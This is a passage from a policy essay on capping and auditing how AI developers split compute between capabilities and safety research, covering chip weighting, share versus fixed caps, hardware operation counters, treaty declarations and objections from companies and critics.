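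H100-equivalents have a different weakness, because a chip's value relative to an H100 depends on the job. Li's Epoch AI analysis, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's AI chips gained 4.6-fold in capacity for running AI agents, but only 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit arithmetic, so newer chips seem to be better at serving customers than their peak speeds suggest. If the newer chip in the example were worth four H100s for serving customers, weights based on that work would put research on H100s at only 20% of the total. For a cap on research, it makes more sense to weight each chip by how well it does research, whatever the company uses it for.

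Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the conversion ratios. To try other ratios, readers would also need the chip-hours for each type of chip in each category. The company's log would contain these, but a disclosure like the sample would not, because it gives only one percentage for each use. A regulator could also set a single list of ratios for all companies and keep it fixed for the length of a promise. The ratios would still be debatable, but a company could not improve its reported share by choosing new ones.

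### Shares and totals

If a company's total compute grows, the amount in any fixed share of it grows too. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the company in Dean and Larsen's example cut its capabilities share from 66% to 20% and its total compute then grew at that rate, it would be using as much compute for capabilities after one year as it did before the cut.

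The cap still causes a delay, because without it the company would have had 3.3 times as much capabilities compute at every point. At the same growth rate, a company that went from 66% to 15% would stay about 15 months behind where it would otherwise have been. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

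Shares also can't show which company does the most research. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity would be more than half of SpaceXAI's. A government worried about the most advanced models would want the totals as well.

A cap on research compute could be a fixed total per company, such as 200,000 H100-equivalents, instead of a share of the company's compute. A fixed cap would not loosen as the company's fleet grew. But it would require large cuts from the biggest developers and none from small ones, while a share cap requires everyone to give up the same proportion. A company might also agree to publish percentages but refuse to reveal the size of its fleet. Auditors need to know that size under either cap, because they can't confirm a percentage without it.

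### What auditors can establish

Auditors can report on money, chips or operations. Money is the easiest to audit, and invoices can help establish chip-hours. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours, the power and the network connections for billing. But each company's records cover only its own service, so they omit chips that a developer owns or rents elsewhere.

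| | Evidence available now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Contracts, invoices and payments | What the chips did |
| Chips and chip-hours | Billing records, power meters and visits to data centres | Which jobs used the hours |
| Operations | The developer's own logs and counters on the chips | Whether someone changed the logs or counters |

Counting chips takes more effort, but needs no new technology. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for ways to check where exported American chips are, who is using them and for what. They chose methods that could be in place within about a year, and consider accredited private auditors among the groups that could carry them out. They suggest the same methods could later help monitor international agreements.

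Outsiders find it harder to establish what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested the software on operators who try to disguise their work. It distinguishes training from other computing, but a cap on capabilities research would require auditors to tell one AI experiment from another.

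*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, proposes recording traces of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. The operator could then show an auditor that the cluster ran no undeclared jobs, which would help with the first of Lifland's two checks. The paper does not cover the second check, finding undeclared chips, or whether the declared jobs complied with the rules.

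### Chips that count their own operations

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, memory use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the weakest of three designs against a determined opponent, because Nvidia built them to find faults and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a more secure design. A separate processor monitors each AI chip inside an enclosure that either shows evidence of tampering or responds to it by disabling the chip. Developers could use it to prove claims about their work without revealing their code or data. Petrie and Aarne want it because a developer with its own data centre could otherwise claim that 80% of its compute served customers when all of it was going into one training run.

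The hard part is adding up operations across many chips without counting any twice. Suppose chips A and B each perform 100 operations. A sends its results to B, whose total becomes 200, and B then sends results back to A. If the chips passed on only their totals, A would add B's 200 to its own 100 and get 300, although the two chips performed only 200 operations.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, each monitor therefore keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data. Whenever a chip sends data, its monitor attaches the whole list. The receiving monitor adds any new chips to its own list and updates an existing entry if the incoming number is higher. In the example, A's list would show 100 for A and 100 for B, for the correct total of 200. For a million chips, a list would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips normally exchange.

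Data from outside the cluster is also a problem, because it could contain the results of earlier training. An auditor could inspect the data and confirm where it came from, or the system could make the developer wait before using it. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the limit is 10²⁶ operations per run and the wait is three months, so reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take at least 30 months.

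Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to build such monitors into all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer used for frontier training. If chip makers started now, chips with monitors would replace the older ones in frontier training between 2030 and 2034. Replacing the network card on existing chips could be faster, but would probably be less secure.

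An operation counter would help most with laws like the EU AI Act, which depend on the total operations used to train a single model. It would help less with a cap on capabilities research, because safety and capabilities experiments can use the same arithmetic and someone would still have to classify the work.

### Declarations under proposed treaties

Proposed international agreements would mostly require two kinds of declaration, one about chips and one about training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would limit training runs by total FLOP. Runs below a lower threshold would need no approval or monitoring. To enforce the limits, member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor their use.

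Plan A, an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, has much the same requirements. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan, chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would also have to enter the size of their training runs in a public database and prove that they were running the code they claimed to be running.

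A country's declarations of its chips and its runs can be checked against each other. The number of chips limits how many operations the country could perform in a year, and the declared runs have to fit within that limit. But as with Iran's centrifuges, a correct count at the declared sites doesn't rule out undeclared ones.

Treaty inspectors could also test the declared runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists two methods: cryptographic proofs of training and rerunning part of the work. To make a rerun possible, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, and an inspector repeats the training between two of them to see whether the results match. A match is good evidence that the declared run took place, but it doesn't show whether there were other runs.

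Verification also involves checking that chips declared for one purpose aren't used for another. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses an agreement that would permit running existing models but prohibit large-scale training. It suggests reviewing training runs and data on monitored clusters and using classifiers to scan what users ask models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

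*Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. This is probably right for amounts and optimistic for allocation. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying workloads are not ready to use today. A treaty to pause training now would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites.

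### Objections and replies

Companies have reasons to keep these records private. A fortnightly report would show competitors when a developer was moving its chips into a large training effort, and the logs behind it contain customers' conversations and research code. Dean and Larsen would leave out the conversations of customers whose contracts forbid keeping them. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving regulators access to training logs only after a delay, when the secrets in them are worth less.

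Some advocates of disclosure also point out that companies used to publish far more. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest article by researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020. This is a fair answer about models already on sale, but it is less convincing for research in progress, which companies didn't announce every two weeks even in 2020.

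The burden is hard to estimate because nobody has tried the full system. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. It compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which also require makers and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. The comparison fits registering chips better than sorting research, because auditors would have to understand thousands of experiments, which is harder than counting pills. Petrie and Aarne warn that manual audits of training logs could take a lot of skilled engineers' time.

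The distinction between capabilities and safety research is the weakest part of the scheme. Dean and Larsen acknowledge many edge cases but argue that the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with compute outside the capabilities category. That goal is clear, but an auditor still has to judge how much an experiment might help future models before anyone knows the results.

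AI Futures Project's earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), tried to avoid the need to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. It would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the code and results of the safety research. A company that used the safety compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors, so auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group therefore suggested starting with a minimum of about 5% and allowing some exceptions.

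In a separate report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests targeting a narrower category of research. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and companies would move compute away from those kinds only after passing a threshold. This would affect less research, but auditors would need to identify particular risky activities instead of capabilities work in general.

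Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, criticises a proposal for licensed private bodies to certify AI developers, arguing that private auditors in a competitive market will put speed and cost ahead of safety. Compute auditors could face the same pressure if each company chose and paid its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their bundles of loans and could take their business elsewhere if a rating was too low. A government could reduce the risk by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund. Lifland wants government support for the auditors where possible, though the disclosures could begin without it.
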